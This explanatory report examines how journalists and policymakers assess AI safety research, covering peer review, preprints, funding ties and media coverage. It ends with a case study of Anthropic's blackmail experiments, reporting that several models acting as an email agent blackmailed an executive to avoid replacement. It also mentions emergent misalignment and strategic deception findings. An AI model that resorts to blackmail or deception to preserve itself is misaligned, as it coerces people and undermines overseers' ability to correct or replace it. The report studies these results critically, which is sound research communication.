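# How journalists and policymakers judge the credibility of AI safety research

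## What counts as AI safety research, and who checks it before publication?

AI safety research studies how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. A typical study tests whether a model will help a stranger make a weapon, or whether extra training removes a habit of deceiving users. Legislators cite these studies in debates over regulation, and newspapers report on them. Few legislators or journalists can judge an experiment on a language model themselves, so they usually rely on peer review, agreement among experts, the name of the institution, and independence from the companies that sell AI. In peer review, other researchers assess a paper and advise a journal or conference whether to accept it.

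Those signals developed around university science, but much AI safety research comes from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These companies release much of their research before any outsider has checked it.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety research. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had a language model sort 69,290 papers that ten AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. They counted a paper as safety if it was mainly about aligning highly capable systems (making them do what their designers intend), interpreting them, or securing them against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They counted work on discrimination, privacy loss and similar harms separately, as AI ethics. By these definitions, safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, and overtook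 ethics. Silva and Oduro think this is a bad boundary because it leaves racial harm outside "safety".

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, defined the field much more broadly. They included work on bias and on failures of products already on sale in "safety and reliability" research, which made up 1,178 of the 9,439 generative AI papers they collected, about one in eight. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review of mainly peer-reviewed work, also looked for risks at every stage from a system's design to its decommissioning. Claims about what "AI safety researchers" study or believe therefore depend a good deal on whom the speaker counts.

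### The documents a reader meets

A reporter or an official will come across this research in roughly eight forms.

| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it first | What outsiders can repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference or journal paper | Researchers of any employer | Several reviewers, then an area chair or editor | Much of it, if the authors release code and data and used a model that others can get |
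| Preprint (a paper made public before, or without, formal review) | The same people | Moderators, who look at form and subject | The same |
| Company blog post | A developer's staff | Colleagues and managers | Little, unless a full paper comes with it |
| System card (a developer's report on a model's abilities, tests and risks, usually published at release) | The developer | The developer, with outside testers for some parts | Public tests on the released model |
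| Risk report (a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how dangerous its models are) | The developer | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | The reasoning, but seldom the internal evidence |
| Third-party evaluation (a test or review by an outside organisation) | The outside organisation | Its own staff; the developer often reads a draft | Little, if the work relied on special access |
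| Forum post | Anyone | Nobody; readers comment afterwards | Whatever the author chooses to share |
| Synthesis report (a panel's summary of existing research for governments) | A panel of experts | Advisers and invited reviewers | The trail of citations |

The last column depends mostly on which model the experiment used. Another team can rerun the whole experiment if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters. If the model is closed, they can try only while the company still offers that version, and they can't examine its internals.

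The same study can also appear in several rows. In early 2025 Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that a model given further training on the narrow task of writing insecure code began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects and to assert that AI should enslave humans. The work also went out as a preprint. That summer Betley and colleagues' *Emergent Misalignment* appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and included versions of the experiment on open models. In January 2026 the journal Nature published a further account, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026), and Nature Asia issued a press release. A reporter who covered the finding in its first week had a forum post and a preprint to cite, while one who waited eleven months could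 cite a Nature paper about the same core result.

System cards and risk reports have no such path. Companies write and publish them, and keep the information a sceptic would want. Strauss and colleagues list logs of how users talk to the model, reports of safety incidents, the data used for later training, and the scores from internal tests. Without these, they argue, independent verification of a company's safety claims is "nearly impossible". That is a little strong, since anyone can test a released model from the outside, but it holds for claims about versions that were never released.

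"Third-party evaluation" can provide an outside check, but the phrase covers very different jobs. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, sorts them into three kinds. In confirmation, outsiders re-run the developer's tests, review the test designs, or read through the argument from results to conclusion. In robustness work, they use their own methods or try to break the safeguards; the forum names METR and Apollo Research as organisations with such methods. In supplementation, they lend expertise to the developer's own team, as when a biologist helps to design a test. The forum describes supplementation as less about evaluating safety claims than about adding capacity, so the "external experts" mentioned in a press release may not have checked the developer's claims at all.

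Confirming a result by replicating the test is often difficult, the forum concedes, because assessors may need a near-identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. The forum, whose members decide how much access to give assessors, also reports that few organisations can do this work, that no technical standards exist for it, and that nobody has settled who should pay.

A synthesis report contains little or no new research. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) is the best-known case. The UK government commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it, and 100 experts contributed. Representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD advised. A secretariat inside the UK's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) organised a review that included comments from civil society and industry. The writers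 considered all the feedback but made the final decisions about the content. They made no policy recommendations. Readers can check a claim against its source, though the source may be a preprint or a system card.

### How journals, conferences and preprint servers check a paper

A journal editor rejects many manuscripts without outside review and sends the rest to a few specialists, usually two to four, who write criticisms. The authors revise, the specialists read the paper again, and the editor decides whether to publish it. This can take a year, but it can also add facts missing from the first version. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preprint about its R1 model in January 2025. When Nature published the reviewed version later that year, the supplementary material gave the cost of training R1 for the first time. It was $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, according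 to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

Most machine learning research goes to conferences instead, which work to a fixed calendar. The rules that NeurIPS (2026), in its *Main Track Handbook*, sets out are fairly typical of the large ones:

1. Authors submit a paper of at most nine pages, without their names.
2. The organisers assign reviewers. Nobody may review a paper by a recent co-author, a doctoral adviser or student, or someone with whom they have shared an employer in the past three years.
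3. Reviewers write their assessments, and the authors reply. They may report new results but may not submit a revised paper.
4. The reviewers discuss the paper with an area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers.
5. The area chair weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection.

The fifth step matters most. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) tells area chairs that their judgement "largely determines our program". This year the organisers also asked area chairs to tell authors, before the authors reply to reviewers, which objections could get the paper rejected.

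No step in this process requires anyone to repeat the experiment. NeurIPS encourages authors to submit code but does not require it, and reviewers need not open the supplementary material. They judge from the paper whether the methods and reasoning are sound. Anonymity is also limited, because authors may post a preprint under their own names during the review. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for it, but they are likely to have seen a paper that newspapers have already covered.

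Leading AI conferences review thousands of papers a year. *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025) reports that NeurIPS accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, or 24.5%. *A Retrospective on the ICLR 2026 Review Process* (ICLR, 2026) reports 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews by 18,054 people, about four each. ICLR accepted 27.4% of valid submissions. Authors withdrew about 5,000 papers during the process, and the acceptance rate among the 13,763 that reached a decision was 39%. ICLR's organisers also used software to find references to publications that do not exist, had at least three people check each suspect paper, and rejected the confirmed cases without further review.

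NeurIPS publishes the reviews and the authors' replies for every paper it accepts, so anyone can read what the specialists objected to. Reporters seem less interested in these exchanges than they should be.

Preprint servers check papers much less thoroughly. Moderation at arXiv, the main one for AI, is explicitly not peer review. Since January 2026 a first-time submitter has needed an endorsement from an established author in the same field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees then check whether the paper has the form of a scholarly article, suits the subject category and contains original research. They can move it to another category, hold it or decline it, and they give the author no feedback on the science.

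AI-written papers have strained this system. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, twice as many as two years earlier. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a temporary limit on submissions per person, currently two a month. Authors who leave in clear signs of unchecked AI text, such as invented citations, risk a one-year suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). In computer science, moderators also look for outside peer review before accepting review articles and position papers, but The Decoder notes that this rule doesn't apply to ordinary research papers. An essay on AI policy therefore faces a stricter test at arXiv than an experiment that claims to show a model deceiving its developers.

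### Who does the research, and who pays for it

Strauss and colleagues compared research by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities wrote 795 safety and reliability papers and the companies wrote 383, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each collected more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Across all generative AI papers, the average company paper had 78 citations and the average university paper had 22.

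Citations show influence, but an influential paper can be wrong. The counts also depend on what companies choose to publish. Output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, and Strauss and colleagues mention competition as a possible reason. Some public company research is also hard to find. OpenAlex, the large scholarly database Strauss and colleagues used, held no Anthropic papers, so they had to collect those from the company's website. An official who searches only academic databases will miss some of the most cited work in the field.

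Developers pay for their own research out of revenue and investors' money. University researchers rely on government grants, foundation grants and sometimes company gifts, including free computing. Taxpayers fund government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The comparison leaves out nonprofits, although they produce many of the evaluations that reach the news. These nonprofits depend largely on donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. The most prominent donor is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its money has come mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

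### Kinds of tie

A tie is a link between a researcher and a party with an interest in the result. Seven kinds come up again and again in this field:

- Employment: an Anthropic scientist publishes a study of Anthropic's own model.
- Shares: a former OpenAI employee writes about the company's safety record and still owns stock in it.
- Grants: a foundation that campaigns for AI regulation pays for a study of AI risk.
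- Consulting: a professor advises a developer for a fee and reviews its claims in public.
- Access: an evaluator can test models before release only while the developer goes on inviting it.
- A possible future job: a doctoral student hopes to be hired by the company whose model the thesis criticises.
- A donor's holdings: a nonprofit takes no company money, but its main donor has invested in a developer.

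A tie becomes a conflict of interest when it could sway the person's judgement, or when a reasonable outsider would expect it to. A donor who funds safety research and is convinced that AI may kill everyone has a stake in alarming results, just as a developer about to launch a product has a stake in reassuring ones. Whether such ties change findings, or only how much people trust them, is an empirical question. The usual responses are disclosure, which tells readers about the tie but doesn't remove it, and recusal, which takes the person out of the decision.

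Disclosure rules cover some ties better than others. NeurIPS requires authors to state who funded the work and any other financial relationship in the previous 36 months that might seem to have influenced it. That covers grants, consulting fees and donated hardware. The rule does not specifically address hoped-for jobs or a donor's investments, and an evaluator's access to a model may not look like a financial relationship. The statement appears in the final version of an accepted paper, so someone who reads the preprint when it makes news may never see one.

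### Three questions inside "credible"

People who call a study credible may mean that its authors are competent, that they have no reason to shade the result, or that others can check it. A study often meets one of these standards but not the others. The people who write a frontier developer's system card may know more about testing that model than anyone else, yet have every reason to want a reassuring result and no way to let outsiders verify it. A student working with a downloaded model and published code may have little experience and no ties to a developer. The inexperience hardly matters, because anyone with the hardware can rerun the experiment. Peer review mostly helps readers judge competence, and disclosure helps them judge motives, but neither does much to help others check the result.

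The study by Strauss and colleagues is a fair test case. Its authors work at a research council and a university and know how to analyze publication data. Three foundations paid for it: the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The authors also want companies to open their data to outside researchers, and their findings support that demand. But they built the dataset from public sources and described how, so a reader can look for mistakes. They point out a large one themselves in a footnote: a paper written entirely at OpenAI, with some 13,000 citations, seems to have dropped out of the data. The study counts only 17,709 citations for all of OpenAI's generative AI research. Including the missing paper would widen the companies' lead in citations.

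## How do journalists find, choose and check AI safety research?

Reporters usually learn of a study from somebody who wants it covered. A university press office sends a release, a company offers a briefing before a launch, or a scientist mentions a new paper during an interview about something else. The reporter then has to decide whether to cover the study, find someone to comment on it, and work out how to explain to readers how uncertain it might be. Researchers have interviewed health and science journalists about this process in some detail. There is less research on AI reporters, and it mostly concerns whom they quote.

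### From release to story

Scientific journals send papers to reporters some days early under an embargo, a promise not to publish before a set time. Reporters give up the chance of a scoop but gain time to read the paper and call a critic. Preprints seldom have an embargo. The authors post the paper and describe it on social media the same day, and the first reporter to write about it has the story alone for a few hours. System cards can leave even less time, because companies usually publish them at launch, when editors mostly want a story about the new model.

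Social media also affects which studies look important. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* (2026), Charlie Warzel, a technology writer at The Atlantic, describes a "swarming effect" in which reporters feel that the whole world is discussing something because their own feed is. Marisa Porto, a journalism professor at the University of North Carolina, complains in the same article that newsrooms rarely go back to ask whether a product worked. Safety research probably has the same problem, because no launch or announcement brings reporters back to an alarming result if another team fails to replicate it a year later.

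*Science in motion* (Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues, 2022) is the fullest account of how journalists decide which research to cover. The researchers interviewed 19 health and science journalists about preprints between July and November 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The journalists wrote for outlets such as the Guardian, the New York Times, Wired and MedPage Today. Most described a trade-off in using preprints. One asked whether readers needed the story now or could wait six to eight weeks for peer review, and usually concluded that they could wait. Others liked preprints because they are free to read and offered an edge over competitors who stuck to journals.

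The main argument against covering a preprint was that it might be wrong. One reporter recalled a study about running and the spread of the virus that "made the rounds" for a week before everyone realised it was "totally bunk". Some journalists thought it best not to cover preprints, while others treated them as a normal part of the job.

An outlet's politics also affect which risks it covers. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to identify the harms described in 31,252 articles published by news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Right-leaning American outlets gave most prominence to malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones gave most prominence to social, economic and environmental harm. A study of whether a chatbot helps people make weapons may therefore be more likely to be covered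 by some outlets than by others, regardless of its quality.

### How reporters check a paper

The journalists whom Fleerackers and colleagues interviewed had four main ways to check a preprint:

- They read it sceptically, asking whether the sample and statistics supported the conclusion and what the authors had left out.
- They compared it with other evidence, ideally from papers that had passed peer review.
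- They sent it to scientists who had no part in the work.
- They went with their gut.

The journalists relied on outside scientists for most of the technical checking. One freelancer described emailing a study to several experts as "my own peer review", which might take a day or two instead of six months. Another thought responsible coverage required asking about ten specialists and printing their disagreements. Several of the journalists admitted that deadlines kept them from checking properly. In Britain the Science Media Centre, a press office for science, saves reporters some of this work by sending out experts' comments on new studies, including preprints.

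Even a journalist with a doctorate told the interviewers that scientific training seldom gave the right expertise to judge a particular paper. Another journalist doubted that reporters can tell good preprints from bad ones, and found the reliance on gut feeling "a little scary".

Almost all of them said that a preprint needs more scrutiny than a journal article. But some admitted that, when a deadline loomed, they relied on peer review instead of checking journal articles themselves. Journalists who know little about academics' debates over research quality may be the most likely to do this. According to the abstract of *From impact metrics and open science to communicating research* (2025), which also draws on interviews with 19 health and science journalists, they trusted peer review more, while better-informed journalists looked harder at methods and analysis. A summary on preLights, a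 site where scientists discuss new preprints, adds that the less informed group also put more weight on prestigious journals. The reporters least able to assess a paper themselves are therefore probably the most influenced by its publication in Nature or at a leading AI conference.

The journalists agreed that they should tell readers when a study has not been reviewed, but their profession has not always done so. *Unreviewed Science in the News*, a doctoral thesis (Fleerackers, 2023), reports an analysis of 521 mentions of 100 COVID-19 preprints across 15 outlets, which found inconsistent labels. Writers often called a preprint "research" or "data", or linked to it without saying what it was. Those stories date from the early months of the pandemic and the interviews from 2021, so reporters may have improved in between, but what journalists say about their caveats is still a poor guide to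 what they print.

### What readers make of the word "preprint"

Even a careful preprint label may not help readers much. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) had about 1,700 Americans, roughly half of them students and half from the general public, read a news story based on a COVID-19 preprint. One version used the word "preprint" and told readers that the study had yet to go through peer review or appear in a journal. The other version left that information out. All the participants then wrote down what they thought "preprint" meant in a science story.

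Fewer than one in five people overall gave an accurate answer (28% of the students and 10% of the general public). To count as accurate, an answer needed to mention only one of these facts: the paper had not been peer reviewed, it was public, or no journal had published it. The explanation improved the students' answers but not the general public's.

In *It's like a trailer for a movie*, a blog post about the study, Fleerackers and Ratcliff write that some readers thought a preprint was a reprint of older work, an article that nobody had proofread, or plagiarised material. Others thought the word meant that the information was complete and credible but had not yet reached a journal's printed edition, according to a commentary on the study at PLOS. That mistake is worse than not knowing the word, because those readers took a warning as an endorsement.

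Many people don't seem to know what peer review is either. Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people from five samples rated preprints and peer-reviewed papers as equally credible, even after reading a short note that preprints lack peer review. Only a longer description of the review process lowered their trust in the preprints. A reporter who wants readers to understand the caveat should probably spend a sentence or two explaining what nobody has checked yet, rather than rely on the term "peer review".

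### How far the pandemic evidence carries over

All of this comes from coverage of a virus. The findings about readers probably carry over well to AI safety, since little in them depends on the subject and people are unlikely to know more about machine learning conferences than about medical journals. The findings about reporters need more caution because they come from nineteen people describing their own habits. All of them worked for outlets in rich countries, and the researchers had picked them because they often wrote about research. An average newsroom may well check research less.

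Reporting on AI research is also harder in some ways than reporting on medical research. A health reporter in 2021 could often wait for the journal version of a preprint. System cards never get a journal version. Other AI research may go to a conference, but reporters would have to wait several months for that version, and the model it studies may be out of date by then.

Journalists' checking methods also work less well for AI safety research. When a model is closed or unreleased, reporters often have no other evidence to compare with a paper's findings, and outside experts can judge little beyond the design of the experiment. Independent experts are harder to find than in medicine, where a reporter could call an epidemiologist at almost any university, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work for one of the developers, used to, or hope to.

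AI reporters, however, have had longer than health reporters to get used to preprints, which were normal in computer science well before the pandemic. When a study used a publicly available model, a technically minded reporter or a consulted expert can also try the prompts, a check that few health reporters could make.

### Whom AI reporters quote

Reporters rely heavily on outside comment, so it matters who gives it. The best-known figures, now dated, come from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI coverage in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles centred on industry products, announcements or initiatives. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and academics about 17%.

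Many of the academics had company ties as well. A second study, the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most-cited AI scholars in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. In both countries, ten people received at least 70% of the mentions, and more than half of the scholars were never mentioned. The 16% who had industry affiliations received 65% of the mentions but only 18% of the academic citations. The statistical model showed no relationship between a scholar's academic citations and news mentions.

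A company job may bring a scholar publicity, since technology companies have large press offices. But the companies were also hiring famous academics at the time, so the publicity may sometimes have come first. Reporters' habits certainly played a part. One British technology journalist told the researchers that "once you find somebody who has got a plausible manner and speaks well", you stick with them, maybe for too long. Others admitted to reusing quotations from rival outlets or press releases, so one appearance led to several more, and reporters had not always interviewed the people they quoted.

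More recent work shows how much an article's tone can depend on its sources. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) analysed 208 articles about AI from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal. About three quarters cited somebody from a company, nearly two thirds cited an expert without a company affiliation, and activists appeared in just eight. The researchers then checked whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion, and counted university scientists who were developing the product as having one.

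| Who is cited in the article | Articles | Mainly positive about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% |
| Only people without a stake, or nobody | 41 | 12% |

The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter writing a cheerful product story has little reason to call a critic, and one investigating a failure may find that the company won't talk. Reporters could also be sceptical without citing a critic, since 21% of the articles that cited only interested parties were still mainly negative. Vicsek and colleagues studied products, so their figures don't directly cover safety research. I would still expect the same pattern there, except that a story would be alarmed rather than enthusiastic if its only source were a group that campaigns on AI risk, discussing its own findings.

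That study appeared in 2026, but its articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, just before ChatGPT. Coverage has changed a good deal since. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Coverage rose tenfold, experts and political leaders became more prominent, and writers linked AI with danger more often. A study of three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil until September 2023 also found more criticism than the usual complaints about hype suggest, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*.

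These newer studies deal mainly with tone and topic. They don't repeat the Reuters Institute's count of sources by employer, so they don't show whether the 2018 figures still describe AI news or whether industry's share of sources has fallen.

### What reporters are told to do, and where they disagree

In 2023 the Columbia Journalism Review published *How to report better on artificial intelligence*, a guide by the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor and the journalists Hilke Schellmann and Ari Sen. They advise reporters to distrust public relations and to find experts outside the technology industry. When a company claims 95% accuracy, they say, reporters should ask what the number measures, what data the developers used, and whether anyone has tested the system in realistic conditions, and should not believe the claim if no one has.

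One of the guide's examples shows why. In 2016 the American health software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals used it without independent validation. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021, it performed much worse than Epic had advertised.

The guide was written for products that may work less well than the seller says. In safety research, by contrast, developers often report that their own models behave badly. The question about realistic conditions still applies, and critics have raised it about staged tests such as the blackmail experiments of 2025. But the advice to distrust the company gives no clear answer, because a reporter could read a developer's report as an admission, which companies rarely make without reason, or as an advertisement for the model's power.

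Reporters disagree about whether to take AI founders and engineers at their word. In The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026), Jasmine Sun, who writes about AI for The Atlantic and her own newsletter, argues that they should. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts huge losses of white-collar jobs, she says, "he believes that", though that doesn't make him right. Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who also works in public relations, replies that these companies have every incentive to mislead and that good reporting "pierces through the marketing veil".

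Sun makes the stronger argument about motives, but motives matter less than either side suggests. Neither sincerity nor a commercial interest determines whether an experiment is good. Reporters can seldom find out what an executive really believes, but they can ask whether anyone outside the company has seen the data.

They also disagree about where AI reporters should work and what they should cover. Sun wants more of them to live in San Francisco, and compares covering AI from elsewhere to covering the White House from San Francisco. Cade Metz of the New York Times, who does live there, recommends travelling to places such as Toronto, Europe and China, where people see the technology differently. Reporters who live near the laboratories have better sources and hear about new research earlier, but they also meet those sources at parties. Warzel wants the press to concentrate on what AI can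 do now rather than on hypotheticals. That would exclude a fair amount of safety research from coverage, because much of it is meant to identify dangers before they arise.

Journalists have no common code for finding, choosing and checking AI safety research. The Objective reported in May 2026 that journalism organisations had issued no consistent standards for covering generative AI, though the Society of Professional Journalists was revising its code of ethics for the first time since 2014. Training is further along, and the AI Accountability Network, run by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, offers courses for reporters and editors on any beat. Their stated aim is "avoiding both hype and unnecessary alarmism".

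### Who pays for the coverage

Checking a study properly takes time, and many newsrooms can't afford it. Donors and AI companies have both stepped in with money.

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that started in 2022, runs the most contested donor-funded programme. Fellows train for three months and then spend nine months in a newsroom, according to its *Fellowship* page. Tarbell pays the fellows, and host newsrooms have included Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News.

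In October 2025 the fellow at NBC News reported in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its court battle with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and intimidating. Krietzberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, presented the subpoenas as routine fact-finding.

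*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC about the reporter's salary, not the reporting. One of Tarbell's donors was the Future of Life Institute, a group that warns about AI risks and appeared in the story. NBC quietly added a note to the article disclosing the connection. OpenAI declined to comment when Tani asked.

Tarbell's executive director, Cillian Crosson, replied that a "strict firewall" separates its funding from what fellows write, and that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Crosson said it was telling that OpenAI was trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing the facts. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and The Verge's parent company told Tani that the fellows answer to the newsrooms' own editors. Coefficient Giving, Tarbell's largest donor, said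 it is not involved in coverage decisions.

OpenAI was right about the disclosure. Readers would want to know that a group in the story helped pay its writer, and NBC should have told them from the start. The omission doesn't make the story false. OpenAI acknowledged the subpoenas, and Tani doesn't mention the company pointing out any factual errors.

The note also named a fairly small donor, the Future of Life Institute. By October 2026 Tarbell had received about $26 million, according to Manifund's database of AI safety grants (*Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*). Coefficient Giving had given 89% of that and the Future of Life Institute $150,000, or less than 1%. The institute's share may have been larger when the NBC story ran.

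Crosson's firewall addresses the charge that donors dictate stories, and neither Tani nor Tarbell's harsher critics cited an example of that. It doesn't address the subtler worry that donors decide which subjects get an extra reporter and what those reporters learn in training. Tarbell does have a view on how soon transformative AI could arrive, and its funding pitch on Manifund lists "scepticism among journalists" that this could happen within 20 years as one of the problems it wants to solve.

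It is harder to say whether that view shows up in the fellows' work. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* (2025) reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But it gave no counts and made no comparison with other AI reporters, who also write a lot about safety and regulation. It acknowledged that some fellows had covered useful applications of AI. Tani credits the fellows with scoops, some critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI, but still thinks editors should hesitate before taking reporters from a funder with "an ideological point of view". Tani's outlet, Semafor, had briefly hosted a Tarbell fellow and ended the arrangement without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on media ethics declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties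 to one of the organisations involved.

Despite the dispute, Tarbell promised in October 2026 to give newsrooms at least $10 million in grants by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, the first $480,000 went to an NPR video podcast by the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR will receive a separate $250,000.

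OpenAI funds newsrooms on a similar scale. In September 2026 it committed another $10 million to the Lenfest Institute's AI fellowships for news organisations, half in cash and half in credits for its own products, and it is the only funder of this round (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). It also pays publishers to license their articles. The Associated Press has such a deal, and Time agreed in June 2024 to open its archive to OpenAI, according to ABC News' *News nonprofit sues ChatGPT maker OpenAI and Microsoft for 'exploitative' copyright infringement*.

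Under the standard that OpenAI applied to NBC, the recipients of these payments also need to disclose them whenever they write about OpenAI. Tarbell's money is more closely tied to a given story, because it pays the salaries of people who report on AI. Licensing fees go to the whole company, and a publisher may come to depend on them. Neither kind of funding has been shown to change what reporters write, and the better evidence on funding effects is about researchers rather than newsrooms.

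Other outlets are in a legal dispute with OpenAI. The New York Times sued the company over copyright in late 2023, and in July 2026 the Times and 16 other media organisations asked a court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A Times reporter who covers a study of OpenAI's models works for a company that is seeking damages from OpenAI.

Critics of this funding also fund journalism and have their own views. The Pulitzer Center's *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* (2026) accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and of pushing stories about extinction. The Center offers its own fellows up to $25,000 each to report on the harms AI does now.

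A single publication can have several of these ties. Time magazine has hosted four Tarbell fellows and licensed its archive to OpenAI, and its former executive editor, Naina Bajekal, is now the communications director of Coefficient Giving. A two-sentence note at the end of an article about AI safety could mention all three.

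## What happened when the blackmail experiments became news?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model. The system card included a few paragraphs about a test in which the model, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, often tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it. Reporters noticed within days. In June Anthropic published a longer study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which put 16 models from several developers through a similar test. Anthropic also released the code, so anyone can compare what the researchers did with what reporters wrote.

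### The test

In the June study, a model plays "Alex", an AI agent that handles email at a company called Summit Bridge and can send messages without anyone's approval. Its standing instructions, known as the system prompt, tell it to serve American interests. It then reads company emails and learns that Kyle Johnson, a new executive, will shut it down that afternoon and install a system with a more global outlook. Other emails show that Johnson is having an affair.

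The researchers deliberately removed the models' other options. Emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that any likely successor to Johnson would do the same. The researchers never told the models to blackmail anyone, but they did prompt them to think through their next steps. They ran the scenario 100 times per model, then had another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, sort the transcripts with some help from simple text matching.

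The researchers also ran milder versions of the experiment. In one, Alex had no assigned goal and the new system had the same priorities, so only the threat of replacement remained. In the control version they removed the threat too, and no model blackmailed anybody.

These are the results for seven of the 16 models. The intervals follow from the published rates by a method explained below.

| Model | Blackmail rate with threat and conflicting goal | 95% interval | Blackmail rate with threat alone |
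|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 96% | 90–98% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 96% | 90–98% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 80% | 71–87% | 0% |
| Grok 3 Beta (xAI) | 80% | 71–87% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 79% | 70–86% | 66% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 15% | 9–23% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 0–4% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 blackmailed Johnson in 80 out of 100 runs when it had a goal to defend, and in none when it didn't. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him almost as often without a goal as with one. Four of the 16 models stayed at 15% or below even in the harshest version. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose to 12% after a small addition to the prompt.

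Anthropic itself listed the experiments' main weaknesses. The researchers forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", while real work usually offers other options. They also put all the important facts close together, which may have nudged the models to use the affair simply because it was there. Anthropic knew of no model, its own or anyone else's, that had behaved this way in real use, and it did not expect these scenarios to be common.

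### From system card to headline

The first headlines used a different number, 84%, which came from another version of the test, reported in the system card. In that version, the model read emails saying that its replacement shared its values, and the system prompt instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Anthropic explained that the scenario left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. It added that the model strongly preferred ethical means, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, when they were available.

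Some early reports made clear that the scenario was artificial. Quartz reported that the company and the supervisor were fictional, and Fortune (2025) acknowledged that the set-up was contrived and had denied the model ethical options. But IBTimes UK's *New Claude Opus 4 Model 'Threatened to Expose Engineers' in Shutdown Test* opened by saying that an AI had reportedly threatened engineers "who tried to deactivate it", which readers could easily take to mean real engineers.

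PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put "84% of rollouts" in its headline without describing the test scenario. (A rollout is one complete run of a test.) The same headline cited an "independent AI safety researcher" who had found more strategic deception in Claude than in any other frontier model. That researcher was Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model. Anthropic reported that this version was far too ready to obey harmful system prompts and that the company had since worked on the problem. It also reported that it had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model. Anthropic had contracted with Apollo for the work, so Apollo was not quite "independent" as most readers understand the word.

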